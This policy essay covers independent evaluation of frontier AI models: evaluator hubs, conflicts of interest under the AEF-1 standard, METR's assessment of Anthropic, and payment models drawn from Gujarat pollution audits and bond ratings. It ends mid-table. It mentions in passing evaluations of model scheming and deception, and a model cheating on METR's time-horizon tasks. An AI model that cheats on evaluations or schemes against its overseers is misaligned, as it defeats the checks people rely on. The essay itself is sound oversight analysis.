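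A hub also decides who can take part. If it requires expensive security measures, it may exclude a three-person team with the right expertise. The American laboratory MET waited 15 years for recognition while federal rules named only its two large competitors. A hub could help small teams by giving them access to secure rooms and lawyers, but the large evaluators on its board might prefer strict entry rules.

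The last drawback is that everyone may end up with the same view of risk. A hub that puts cyber attacks first and leaves persuasion until later makes that choice for all 15 teams. However, independent teams don't necessarily spread their work across different risks. In *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI*, Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues (2023) listed six third-party evaluators they knew of in September 2023. Three of the six worked on deception and only one on biology. Evaluators that worked with frontier developers appeared to ignore wider harms, such as damage to financial systems.

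### The proposals of 2023 and 2024

Gruetzemacher and colleagues proposed an international consortium of AI developers and third-party evaluators that would set priorities among evaluations, delegate the work, accredit evaluators and produce standards. It would also help coordinate the response when an evaluation revealed a serious risk. They hoped the consortium would address the poor division of labour, barriers to sharing knowledge and "races to the bottom", in which competition drives quality down.

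Having developers as members would make access easier to arrange. It could also give them a say in which evaluations came first and who was fit to do them, a serious drawback for an organisation that is supposed to make evaluators more independent. People from Apollo Research and SaferAI helped write the plan, which was intended as a starting point. The next steps were to gather comments, do more research and hold workshops before writing a final proposal and seeking funding.

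Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024) were less ambitious. In *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, a RAND working paper on general-purpose AI (GPAI), they proposed that the EU appoint a vetted group of independent researchers to maintain evaluation standards and revise them as models changed. They worried that fixed standards could do more harm than good in such a young field.

They considered two bodies that could host the task force, both already created by the AI Act. The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts is responsible for helping to develop methods for evaluating general-purpose models. The Advisory Forum has CEN, the European standards body, as a permanent member. CEN has a cooperation agreement with ISO, so a method could move from the Forum towards becoming an international standard. The AI Act's first standard took over two years, so the panel looks better suited to test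 methods, which need frequent revision, and the Forum to terms and report formats.

The task force would also have promoted portability, so that one organisation could easily run another's tests. If 15 teams each have to adapt their tests to six developers' systems, they may have to do 90 separate pieces of engineering. Common software reduces this work, just as a hub reduces the number of contracts. Paskov and colleagues mention Inspect, UK AISI's evaluation software, and METR's Task Standard, a common format for test tasks. Evaluators can share tools like these without joining an organisation or giving it confidential data.

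In September 2026, the leaders of Finland and Norway raised the idea of a much larger hub in a statement on frontier AI that 22 political leaders endorsed. The signatories asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification, and convene governments when AI systems crossed defined thresholds, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). The statement doesn't create an agency or define the thresholds. The United States and China, home to most frontier developers, did not sign it. In Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, predicts that an international framework will be very hard to create before the United States has its own.

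### The AI Evaluator Forum and AVERI

Evaluators themselves have built something much smaller. Transluce founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, according to Transluce's *Governance*. The forum launched publicly in San Diego and described itself as a network of leading independent evaluation organisations that work in the public interest. It published AEF-1 on 4 December 2025.

The Forum's influence depends on what evaluators agree to do. NPR reports that several have adopted AEF-1 voluntarily. Because SecureBio followed it, readers learned how little time the team had with GPT-6 Astra, but the team didn't get more time as a result.

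The Forum's open letter on embedded evaluators asked developers for much more, and it now has over 200 signatures. The signatures don't bind developers, and Transluce itself later accepted weaker terms from OpenAI. An association can't easily prevent this, because if 14 teams refuse a bad contract and the fifteenth signs it, the developer still gets its evaluation. A formal agreement among evaluators to refuse such contracts might also raise competition law problems.

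AVERI focuses on how audits should work and why companies would accept them. Miles Brundage, who led policy research at OpenAI, cofounded it in 2025 and officially launched it in January 2026. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage calls it a think tank that wants to make outside audits of frontier AI "effective and universal". Fortune reports that AVERI is also working on auditing standards. Its director of standards, Patricia Paskov, is the lead author of the task force paper. The Decoder reports that AVERI has $7.5 million in funding, some of it from employees of AI companies.

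AVERI cannot order a developer to accept an audit. Without a legal requirement, it hopes that business customers and insurers will insist on audits. That could work when the customer is a bank that can choose between several models. It is less likely to work for a model that a developer uses only internally, because there are no customers who could refuse to buy it.

Neither the Forum nor AVERI has taken on the consortium's central task of deciding which evaluator should assess which developer. Governments work together on evaluation methods through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, but it doesn't assign evaluators to developers either.

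### One biology evaluation under two forms

Suppose a developer wants to claim that its new model gives novices no serious help with biological weapons. To test this claim, one team needs security clearance to compare the model's answers with classified information, and another needs a laboratory and experience running trials with novices. The results then have to go into a standard report so that readers can compare them with results for other models.

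Under separate contracts, the developer negotiates with each of the two teams. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research told NPR that outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. A trial with novices would probably take months, so the laboratory team would have to start with an earlier version of the model. The cleared team might test a later version with different safeguards.

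The two teams may not be free to discuss their findings. If the cleared team finds that the model gives dangerous advice on a particular step, the laboratory team may never learn that its novices should have tried a harmless version of that step. The developer, which receives both reports and writes the summary that most people will read, can see the gap but has little reason to point it out.

A lead evaluator could keep standing subcontracts with both teams and start work as soon as the developer gave notice. The lead would make sure both teams tested the same version, or at least explain any differences. The cleared team could tell the laboratory team which steps mattered, as far as secrecy rules allowed, and the lead would combine the findings in one report. This arrangement takes three contracts instead of two for one developer, but eight instead of 12 for six developers, because the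 lead can reuse the same two subcontracts.

If none of the lead's staff had clearance, the lead would have to take the cleared team's conclusion on trust. A government institute could read the classified evidence and confirm that the public summary was fair. The laboratory team would also need a contractual right to publish a dissent, in case it thought the lead had played down its results.

The standard report would leave some room for judgement. At a discussion that UK AISI summarised, participants thought that templates could be useful for third-party evaluators, but it was unclear how flexible the templates should be because the range of possible evaluations is so wide. In this case, a template could cover the basic conditions of the test and let the teams describe the novices' tasks in whatever way suited the study.

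### One hub or several competing evaluators?

The signatories of the Forum's letter want developers to admit several evaluation groups. OpenAI also says it will keep working with multiple third parties for "diverse expertise and approaches", ITPro reports.

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack is a good argument for a second team. Mother Jones reports that the three outside researchers had two days on site at first and six in total. They had so much material to read that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered significantly less reliable than human researchers. Another team with a different approach might have found things they missed. If two evaluators each have a 30% chance of overlooking a problem and their mistakes are independent, both will overlook it 9% of the time. The benefit shrinks if they use the same tools on the same records, because they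 will tend to make the same mistakes.

Competition can also make evaluators more timid. California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators admit to being careful because they want developers to let them back in. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, compares the situation to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when there were several rating agencies, so bond sellers could shop around for the rating they wanted.

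This objection applies mainly when developers choose their own assessors. If a clearing house assigned the assessors, there could still be many, with different methods and views of risk, but a developer couldn't reject one for being too strict. The clearing house could also occasionally give two teams the same assignment and compare their results. Siegel-Singh wants evaluators to share their work so that others can judge its quality, and a clearing house could make sharing a condition of taking part.

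But the clearing house would be useless if developers could bypass it. Today a developer that dislikes the assigned assessor can sign its own contract with another. To prevent this, the clearing house would need the backing of a government, insurers and large customers, or a common fund that pays the assessors, such as the one Koivula and Tlaie propose. Evaluators can't create that backing by themselves, but they can agree on a standard contract and a common report format. This would bring much of the saving in the 90-contract example and leave all 15 teams free to disagree with one another.

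## What makes an evaluator independent?

A standard contract can give 15 evaluators the right to disagree with a developer, but they also have to be willing to use it. Ideally, an evaluator has nothing to gain or lose from the result. No evaluator fully meets that standard, since even a government institute wants developers to cooperate next time. The important questions are how strong such ties are, who can influence the work through them, and whether readers know about them.

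Ties to a developer can change an evaluator's findings. An evaluator has to decide how long to keep trying after a model fails a task, whether to believe an engineer's explanation, and whether to write "no evidence of a problem" or "we could not tell". If each of these decisions slightly favours the developer, the report can be misleading even though every sentence in it is true.

### Four kinds of dependence

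A company that owns an evaluator or sits on its board can influence which projects the evaluator takes on. Suppose the board approves a study of a model's biology knowledge but postpones a study of the company's internal monitoring, where the company is weaker. The biology report may be excellent, but nobody has examined the monitoring. An evaluator controlled by a competitor might have the opposite bias and look hardest where it expects to find something embarrassing.

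An evaluator that gets most of its income from one developer may soften its findings, writing that safeguards "could be improved" when a less dependent evaluator would write that they failed. Koivula and Tlaie point to research on financial auditing in which such incentives biased findings in management's favour. Non-cash benefits can also create dependence. METR uses free tokens from AI companies for research and engineering as well as evaluations, so a developer that withdrew its tokens could slow down work unrelated to that developer's assessment.

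Careers and personal ties affect whom an evaluator believes. An evaluator who used to work at a company, or hopes to work there soon, may accept an employee's explanation of a strange log entry when someone without those ties would ask for the data. Koivula and Tlaie add that people who leave AI companies often can't sell their shares for some time, so they may still gain from the company's success while assessing it.

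An evaluator that relies on developers for future access has a reason to avoid disputes with them. METR, for example, set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions in its Frontier Risk Report because it wanted to keep good relations with the companies. But METR (2026) also openly criticised Anthropic, writing in the original version of a May review that the company's report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic still gave METR internal data for another assessment that August, and in October made it the only evaluator in the top tier of its access programme. This is encouraging, but it is one case, and readers cannot see the criticisms that evaluators decide not to make.

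Access can also let the developer watch the evaluator. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that it is hard to fully trust an evaluator's independence or results if the evaluator lacks privacy. A developer that can read every prompt knows which weakness the evaluator suspects, and could fix it while leaving similar ones alone. An evaluator who knows this may avoid prompts that look hostile. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which, according to three Google DeepMind researchers, Google could not see the evaluator's test prompts. This protection suits tests of a model but not questions put to employees, who have to see the questions to answer them.

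### What AEF-1 requires

AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independent evaluations, runs to about 19 pages and includes a checklist for evaluators to complete.

AEF-1 requires that the "system provider", meaning the developer, "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator". It handles conflicts of interest mainly by requiring the evaluator to disclose clearly any potential conflict relevant to the evaluation. More specific provisions cover equity that a competitor holds in the evaluator, and whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor.

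Access includes enough time to do the work, often 20 business days or more. The transparency provisions matter most when an evaluation doesn't meet such conditions, as when SecureBio had four days with GPT-6 Astra.

In its September 2026 letter on embedded evaluators, the AI Evaluator Forum names three early adopters of AEF-1. Transluce used it for an evaluation of how models behave in conversations about mental health, METR used it for the Frontier Risk Report, and SecureBio refers to it in its principles. All three had speakers at the Forum's launch, and METR says it contributed to the standard. The people who wrote the standard are thus the main ones applying it, and they fill in the checklist about themselves. That is normal for a new professional standard, but outsiders have to find any gaps in the answers from what the evaluators publish.

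### A completed checklist: METR on Anthropic

METR used the checklist again in its assessment of how fast Anthropic is improving its models, published on 5 November 2026. METR worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). It had data on training and computing power, results from unreleased models, and interviews with staff. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be between 1.3 and 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's own use of AI, again with a lot of uncertainty.

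METR did well on AEF-1's measure of time, with more than 50 working days. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR also took no payment. METR answered "No" when asked whether anyone on the team also worked for Anthropic or a competitor.

One of the evaluators, however, was in talks with Anthropic about a job. Joe Bak-Coleman, a researcher who also studies industry ties in academia, points this out in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) and links to the disclosures in METR's report. METR's "No" was accurate, because a person discussing a job doesn't yet have it. But someone who read only that answer would have missed the most important personal conflict in the assessment.

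The conflict matters more than usual here because outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. Infobae reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful for its conclusions, so the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said its researchers had "complete independence to form their own conclusions".

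The wide range in METR's estimate also leaves room for unconscious bias. An evaluator could have argued in good faith for a headline figure of 1.5 or 2.5, since both fit the evidence. It is unclear which figure someone hoping to join Anthropic would prefer. The company was weeks away from a possible record stock market debut, and investors might welcome news that its models were improving twice as fast, but a regulator might treat the same finding as a reason to intervene.

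In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated this dramatic figure as very weak evidence. Nothing public suggests that the job talks affected the result.

Under METR's conflict-of-interest policy, staff write down the full details of a potential conflict and how the person contributed to the work. They then ask whether, if METR published all this, "a reasonable person not affiliated with METR" would have materially less trust in the assessment. The answer depends heavily on the person's role. Few readers would worry if someone applying for a job at the developer had only checked some arithmetic, but more might if that person had interviewed the developer's staff and decided how far to believe them.

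### Bak-Coleman's criticisms

An earlier post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), examines the Forum's twelve member organisations and describes a pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. Rajiv Dattani, for example, is a board member and former chief operating officer of METR and was a founding adviser at Transluce. Page Hedley, who runs the Forum member Guidelight, previously advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and worked for Longview Philanthropy, whose pooled funds are among METR's donors.

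Many of these charities are connected to effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good and has spent heavily on reducing risks from AI. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some evaluators have been attacked for their ties to the movement. These ties could bias findings in either direction. A donor with shares in an AI company may prefer reassuring results, while a donor who expects AI to cause a catastrophe may prefer to fund people who find danger.

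Bak-Coleman asks how the public would react if oil companies' investors funded a charity that set up the evaluators of oil companies. He argues that the structure of such arrangements matters more than anyone's intentions, and that the public has to see evaluators as independent for their oversight to be legitimate. The oil comparison is a fair test of public trust. His tobacco comparison is less apt, because he links to a statement about a foundation that Philip Morris itself funded, while METR takes no money from AI companies. He also doesn't show that any of these connections changed a finding.

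People involved with the Forum responded by pointing him to AEF-1. In his second post, on 3 December, he argued that the standard was full of loopholes. The Forum is not known to have published a reply. Most of the gaps he identifies are real, although the general duty to disclose conflicts covers more than the specific questions do:

| Tie | What AEF-1 provides, according to Bak-Coleman | Comparable rule |
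|---|---|---|
| Past job or consulting work | The employment question covers current work only | The journal PNAS counts interests from the previous 48 months |
| Job offer under discussion | No specific question | METR's own policy covers "any potential conflict(s)" |
| Control by a competitor | No ban, but the evaluator must disclose a competitor's equity | American heart-medicine guidelines treat ties to makers of competing products as relevant |
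| Shares held by a sister | No specific question | METR's "reasonable person" test could cover them |
| Hope of future access | No effective remedy | The Forum's letter calls for protection from retaliation |
| Donor with a stake in an AI company | The stake can remain undisclosed | METR refuses donations from frontier developers' employees, but this doesn't exclude outside investors |

The lack of a look-back period is the easiest gap to demonstrate. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and then worked on the Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI, but the report's checklist omits his recent job. Luke Hewitt advised OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion and contributed to the documentation for GPT-4o. He later coauthored Transluce's mental health report, which evaluated GPT-4o. PNAS's rule would require authors to declare recent interests like these. It wouldn't necessarily bar them from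 the research, so neither case shows that the person should have stayed out of the evaluation.

Bak-Coleman is also right that AEF-1 doesn't expressly prohibit OpenAI from controlling an evaluator that assesses Anthropic, or the reverse. The Forum's later letter says that no frontier AI company should own or govern an embedded evaluator. Adding that sentence to AEF-1 would close most of this gap.

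Smaller investments are harder to judge. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and in November 2026 OpenAI chose Goodfire as one of its embedded assessors. If Anthropic still has its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not block the work. Bak-Coleman notes that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. A minority stake may give an investor little influence. Goodfire also works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so the bigger concern may be keeping OpenAI's training methods away from a competitor.

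Bak-Coleman gives the example of an evaluator who transfers his shares in a company to his sister and then assesses the company. AEF-1's general rule on conflicts could require him to disclose this, but only if he recognises it as relevant. A specific question about family ties would be more reliable, because people with a conflict are poorly placed to decide whether it matters.

One of his weaker complaints is that AEF-1 takes 19 pages while a medical editors' policy on conflicts of interest takes about one, since AEF-1 also covers access, time and transparency. His point that almost all of AEF-1's 39 references concern AI is more useful, because medicine has dealt with industry funding for much longer and its rules would have been easy to borrow.

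A standard for evaluators also can't do much to protect an evaluator's future access, because the developer decides whom to invite back. Contracts could help by fixing the period of access in advance and continuing it for some months after publication, so that a developer couldn't end access right after a bad report. The developer could still decline to renew the contract when it expires.

### When the experts come from the industry

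Most people who can evaluate a frontier model have either worked for a developer or could easily get a job with one. Miles Brundage of AVERI, for example, came from OpenAI. This experience is useful because someone who has worked on a large training run knows which records should exist and can tell when an engineer's excuse makes no sense. If evaluators refused to hire anyone from the industry, developers could mislead them more easily.

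Disclosure takes little effort and allows evaluators with ties to developers to remain available. AEF-1 could require evaluators to list jobs, consulting work and job discussions from the past four years, along with shares held by close relatives. But readers would find this information hard to use. If they learned that one evaluator had discussed a job with Anthropic, they still couldn't tell whether the estimate of a twofold acceleration was too high or too low.

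Recusal removes a person with a conflict of interest from the assessment. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) applies it to anyone Apollo considers to have a financial interest in the company under evaluation. Recusal works well when the tie is to a single company. Suppose an evaluator has ten researchers, of whom two recently left OpenAI, one Anthropic and one Google. If each avoids only a former employer, eight can assess OpenAI and nine can assess Anthropic. If ties to competitors also count, as Bak-Coleman's medical example would suggest, none of those four can assess any of the three companies, and the evaluator loses the people who know the most about how developers work.

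The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology use a compromise that would suit AI evaluation better. A guideline panel member with a tie to a relevant company, including a competitor, can join the discussion but can't vote on the affected recommendations. A former Google engineer could likewise help colleagues understand OpenAI's training records but leave the conclusions to others. Full recusal makes more sense when an evaluator is discussing a job with a company. The evaluator should tell their employer as soon as talks begin and stop working on evaluations of that company, because the possible reward is recent, personal and still undecided.

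Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between developers and evaluators. A researcher who leaves a developer might have to wait a year before assessing it, and an evaluator might have to wait a year before joining a company they have assessed. The first kind of wait makes a researcher's expertise less current, and this problem is growing. NDTV reports that METR found Anthropic had apparently made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before, so a researcher's knowledge could be badly out of date by the end of the wait.

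The second kind of delay would target job offers directly but could make recruitment harder. METR advertises base salaries competitive with those at top AI companies, but as a nonprofit it can't offer shares as a company about to go public can. A contractual ban on taking a new job could also be hard to enforce in California, where METR is based. An evaluator can more easily control which staff work on an assessment than where they work afterwards.

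Using several evaluators reduces the effect of any one person's conflict, provided that they don't all have similar ones. Two teams that each have a 30% chance of missing a problem will both miss it only 9% of the time, but only if their mistakes are independent. If each team's chance of missing it is *p* and their mistakes have a correlation of *ρ*, the chance that both miss it is:

*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

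With a correlation of 0.5, the figure rises from 9% to about 20%. Shared donors, advisers and former employers could increase the correlation, even between competing organisations. Developers could reduce it by choosing a second team from a university or government institute with different funding and fewer former industry staff. That team might need more time to understand the developer's systems, but it would be less likely to share the first team's assumptions.

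## Who should pay for the assessment?

A university team with its own grant is freer to criticise a developer than an evaluator that depends on developers' fees and has to think about its next contract. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that an auditor with an unfavourable report has to wonder, "Is my business going to dry up?" That risk depends on who chooses the next auditor and where the money comes from.

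### When does a soft report pay?

Suppose an evaluator finds that a model's safeguards are weak. It could say so, or it could shade the report, which means making it kinder than the evidence supports. In purely financial terms, shading pays when

*d* × *V* > *q* × *L*

Here *d* is how much a bad report lowers the evaluator's chance of being rehired, *V* is the value of keeping the client, *q* is the chance that someone catches the evaluator shading a report, and *L* is what the evaluator then loses in fines, damages and business from other clients.

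In an invented example, *d* is 0.3, *V* is $10 million, *q* is 0.05 and *L* is $20 million. An honest report costs the evaluator 0.3 × $10 million = $3 million in expected business, while shading the report costs it 0.05 × $20 million = $1 million in expected penalties. Shading therefore leaves it $2 million better off in expectation, even though getting caught would cost twice what the client is worth.

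Random assignment lowers *d*. If a neutral body draws the next evaluator from a pool, a developer unhappy with a report can do little more than complain, and *d* might fall to 0.02. An honest report would then cost the evaluator only $200,000 in expected business, so shading the report would no longer pay.

Re-checks raise *q*. If a second team repeats one assessment in five and always exposes shading, the chance of getting caught rises from 5% to 24%, and the expected penalty rises to $4.8 million, well above the $3 million at stake. But if the second team recognises shading only half the time, the chance is 14.5% and the expected penalty is $2.9 million, slightly less than the amount at stake, so shading still pays. Re-checks of AI evaluations would probably be closer to this weaker kind, because two honest teams can easily get different results. They would work much better alongside random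 assignment, because the $2.9 million expected penalty would then have to outweigh only $200,000.

Few evaluators would do this calculation explicitly, but the inequality still describes the pressure on them, which can have an effect even if everyone is honest. A developer that chooses its own evaluators can keep rehiring the ones whose methods happen to be lenient, and after a few years those evaluators will have most of the business. Random assignment would prevent this, but heavier penalties wouldn't, because nobody has done anything wrong.

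METR assesses risks for free, but it still has this problem. Access to unreleased models is very valuable to it, so *V* isn't zero.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on payment comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential have had to commission an audit every year. The auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures the plant's pollution, and sends a report to the plant and the state's pollution regulator. The plant chooses and pays the auditor.

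On paper, the system had strong safeguards. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years and could audit no more than 15 plants a year. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports. Yet plants and auditors said a report could cost as little as $200–300. Taking the measurements cost more than that, so some auditors presumably didn't take them.

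Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative with the regulator over two years. All 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions took part. A random draw put 233 of them into the new system, according to 3ie, one of the study's funders, and the rest went on choosing and paying their own auditors. The new system changed four things:

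- Each plant had to use an auditor drawn at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee, fixed in advance, that covered the measurements and left a modest profit.
- Independent technical agencies made unannounced visits to repeat some of the readings at the same spots, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew that the chance of a re-check was 20%.
- From the start of the second year, auditors' pay depended on how accurate the re-checks showed them to be.

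The researchers also sent the agencies to a random sample of plants under the old system, to compare reported and actual pollution in both groups. Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, and many of the false readings were just below it. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to file such false reports. Plants in the new system then polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts.

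Some auditors worked in both systems at once, and the improvement held when Duflo and colleagues compared each one's reports across the two. The same people, with the same training and certificates, told the truth more often when the plant wasn't paying them. This makes it hard to argue that professional standards alone will protect AI evaluators from their clients' influence.

The experiment can't show which of the four changes produced the results, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Together they affected everything in the inequality except the size of the client. Random assignment reduced *d*, the re-checks raised *q*, and the better fee raised *L*, because auditors had more to lose if the regulator struck them off. Some non-experimental evidence suggests that paying for accuracy helped in the second year. An AI fund that copied only the central pool would therefore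 be relying on a change that was never tested on its own.

Several of the safeguards that failed in Gujarat have also been proposed for AI. Koivula and Tlaie, for example, want assessors to be accredited and to rotate after a set period. These measures may be worthwhile, but Gujarat had both, and its audits were still unreliable until the way auditors were paid, assigned and checked changed.

The experiment's re-checks are harder to apply to AI. A plant's emissions have a true value, and another agency can measure them two weeks later with similar equipment. METR's estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon varied enormously depending on how it scored cheating, so a re-check that disagreed with the first result wouldn't prove that anyone had deliberately skewed it. The re-checking team could instead read the first team's logs and check whether its conclusions followed from them. That would catch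 a misleading summary, but not a test that the first team had chosen because it was easy.

Random assignment also requires a pool of interchangeable auditors. Any certified firm in Gujarat could test a plant's waste water, but SecureBio can't replace Apollo Research in a study of scheming. With only two or three qualified teams in a field, a developer could guess which one it would get, and the same team might be drawn several times in a row.

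Finally, the plants couldn't refuse an audit without risking closure, and the regulator often punished serious polluters. Duflo and colleagues think plants cut their pollution because they expected the regulator to get more reliable reports. If no one acts on the results, honest reporting on AI might do little more than change readers' opinions.

### Bond ratings before and after issuers paid

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) used to charge the investors who read their ratings. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds, and S&P did the same in July 1974. For the four years in between, both agencies rated the same bonds, but only Moody's charged the issuers.

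*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares Moody's and S&P's ratings of corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. Before July 1974, when only Moody's charged issuers, it gave the same bond a higher rating than S&P did. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose by an average of about a fifth of a rating category, and the difference disappeared. The higher rating cut the issuer's interest rate by roughly a tenth of a percentage point, which saved $51,000 a year at 1974 prices.

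The rise alone doesn't show that S&P's new ratings were too generous, because its old ones might have been too harsh. But the published version, Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), found an increase only for bonds that were likely to bring higher fees or had lower credit quality. If S&P had simply been correcting harsh ratings, its ratings for other bonds should have risen too.

Unlike the Gujarat study, this one isolates the change in who paid, but it wasn't a randomised experiment. Using Moody's as a benchmark removes the effects of changes across the whole bond market, though S&P may have changed in other ways around 1974.

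A bias of a fifth of a rating category is modest, but an equally modest bias in an AI evaluation could change a decision if the result were close to a threshold, such as the one between "some" and "serious" help with a biological weapon. The pressure on AI evaluators may also be greater than it was on S&P. A rating agency can sell to a great many issuers, whereas an AI evaluator that charges developers may have about six potential clients and could lose a sixth of its income if one left. This is an inference from the size of the market, since nobody has run the equivalent study on AI evaluators.

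The Progressive Policy Institute, an American think tank, defends charging issuers. It argues that this gives the market a stronger and less biased signal than charging investors or having government sponsor the ratings. It points out that even among the mortgage-backed securities at the centre of the 2008 crisis, those with lower ratings defaulted more often. This shows that the agencies ranked the securities in roughly the right order. The ratings could still have been too high overall, and the level of a rating is what matters for AI if the question is whether a model is safe enough to release.

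Charging the people who use a report can also bias the assessment. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, found that Egan-Jones, an agency that investors pay, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Financial rules make some investors hold more capital against bonds with low ratings, so an investor who wants a risky, high-yielding bond also wants the agency to rate it well. In AI, a hospital that needs an audit report before it can use a model might want a pass as much as the developer does. It is safest to charge someone who loses money if the report is wrong.

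### What does an evaluation cost?

Brundage and colleagues estimate that a limited audit costs $300,000–600,000 in total and a moderate one $1 million or more. Most of that is probably spent on staff. Apollo has six researchers at OpenAI for four months, which is two person-years of work. Assuming a researcher costs $400,000 a year including overheads, the team costs $800,000 for those four months.

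A single automated test is much cheaper. UK AISI would need about 80 runs on its cyber range to compare two versions of a model properly, at up to 100 million tokens a run. That is up to 8 billion tokens, or $40,000 at an assumed price of $5 per million. Twenty comparisons at that price would cost as much as Apollo's team. Trials with human volunteers add the cost of participants, supervisors and sometimes a laboratory.

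Developers often give evaluators free computing. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's promise to give Apollo the tools and computing it needs for independent testing. Free computing saves donors money and is sometimes the only option, since nobody sells access to an unreleased model. But it lets the developer decide how thorough the tests can be. A contract could deal with this by fixing the token budget before testing starts, or by having a third party pay for tokens at the public price.

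Security costs depend more on the material an evaluator holds than on how many tests it runs. A team that only sends queries needs little beyond good passwords and careful staff, while one that handles training records may need separate computers, a locked room and someone to watch for intruders. Legal costs come from negotiating access, liability and redactions, and a bad report can lead to more negotiation.

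Evaluators can share some of these costs, including the cost of designing tests. In 2024 the Audacious Project, a group of donors housed at the conference organisation TED, committed about $38 million to Project Canary, a joint programme by RAND and METR. RAND (2024) said the two would share their methods and tools with other researchers, which would make it much easier for new organisations to start. Each assessment still needs its own people to test the model, question the developer's staff and interpret the results.

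Sharing the cost of tests matters a lot in such a small market. Suppose a set of biology tests costs $3 million a year to build and keep up to date, and each assessment costs another $200,000. If six developers each release three major models a year, there are 18 assessments to do. One evaluator doing them all would spend about $370,000 on each. Five competing evaluators with their own tests would do an average of 3.6 assessments each and spend about $1 million on each one. Competition nearly triples the cost in this example because all five evaluators do the same preparation.

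If the five rivals shared one set of tests, they would avoid most of that extra cost, but any mistakes in the tests would affect all their evaluations. A leak would also let a developer train on the questions every evaluator used. It would be safer to share the software and security facilities but keep at least two separate sets of questions for the most serious risks.

### Why money alone won't produce more evaluators

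Evaluators have recently raised much more money. CNBC reports that METR secured $71 million in commitments in six months, compared with $13.6 million in total contributions in all of 2024. Both figures come from METR, which announced the first and gave the second in its latest US tax filing. They aren't directly comparable, because donors may spread a commitment over several years. If METR received the $71 million over three years, it would get about $24 million a year.

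That would still be more than METR recently thought it needed. METR's *November 2025 progress report* said that it could make excellent use of about $5 million in 2026 for each of its three main lines of work, or $15 million in all. But METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, has said that it is struggling to hire enough researchers despite the money, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff. In January, Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people in the whole field worked full time on frontier AI. They thought evaluators could probably cover most developers at the lower levels of assurance by recruiting from related fields, but could not immediately meet demand for the highest levels.

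If funding grows faster than the supply of qualified people, some of the money will go into higher salaries as evaluators hire from one another. Training programmes and university grants would take longer to have an effect, but they would increase the supply and produce evaluators who had never worked for a developer.

Liability makes the shortage worse, although some liability is necessary. An evaluator with only $2 million to lose has an *L* of $2 million, even if a court orders it to pay more. In the earlier example, where an honest report costs $3 million in expected business, shading the report would be profitable even if detection were certain. Requiring evaluators to carry insurance could fix this, provided the policy didn't shield an evaluator that lied.

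But courts can also punish honest mistakes. If each assessment carried a 1% chance of a $40 million judgment, roughly what the Aix court ordered TÜV Rheinland to pay in advances, the expected cost would be $400,000, which could double the price of a limited audit. Brundage and colleagues recommend a "safe harbor", or legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow established best practices. A safe harbor that covered honest errors but not knowing misstatements would keep the penalty for shading findings high without driving careful evaluators away.

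### Who could pay?

Five sources of money are realistic. Speed in the table means how soon the money could reach evaluators.

| Who pays | Independence | Stability | Speed | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assessed developer | Weak, because it can choose someone else next time | Good until the first serious dispute | Immediate | Large, since developers can easily afford it |
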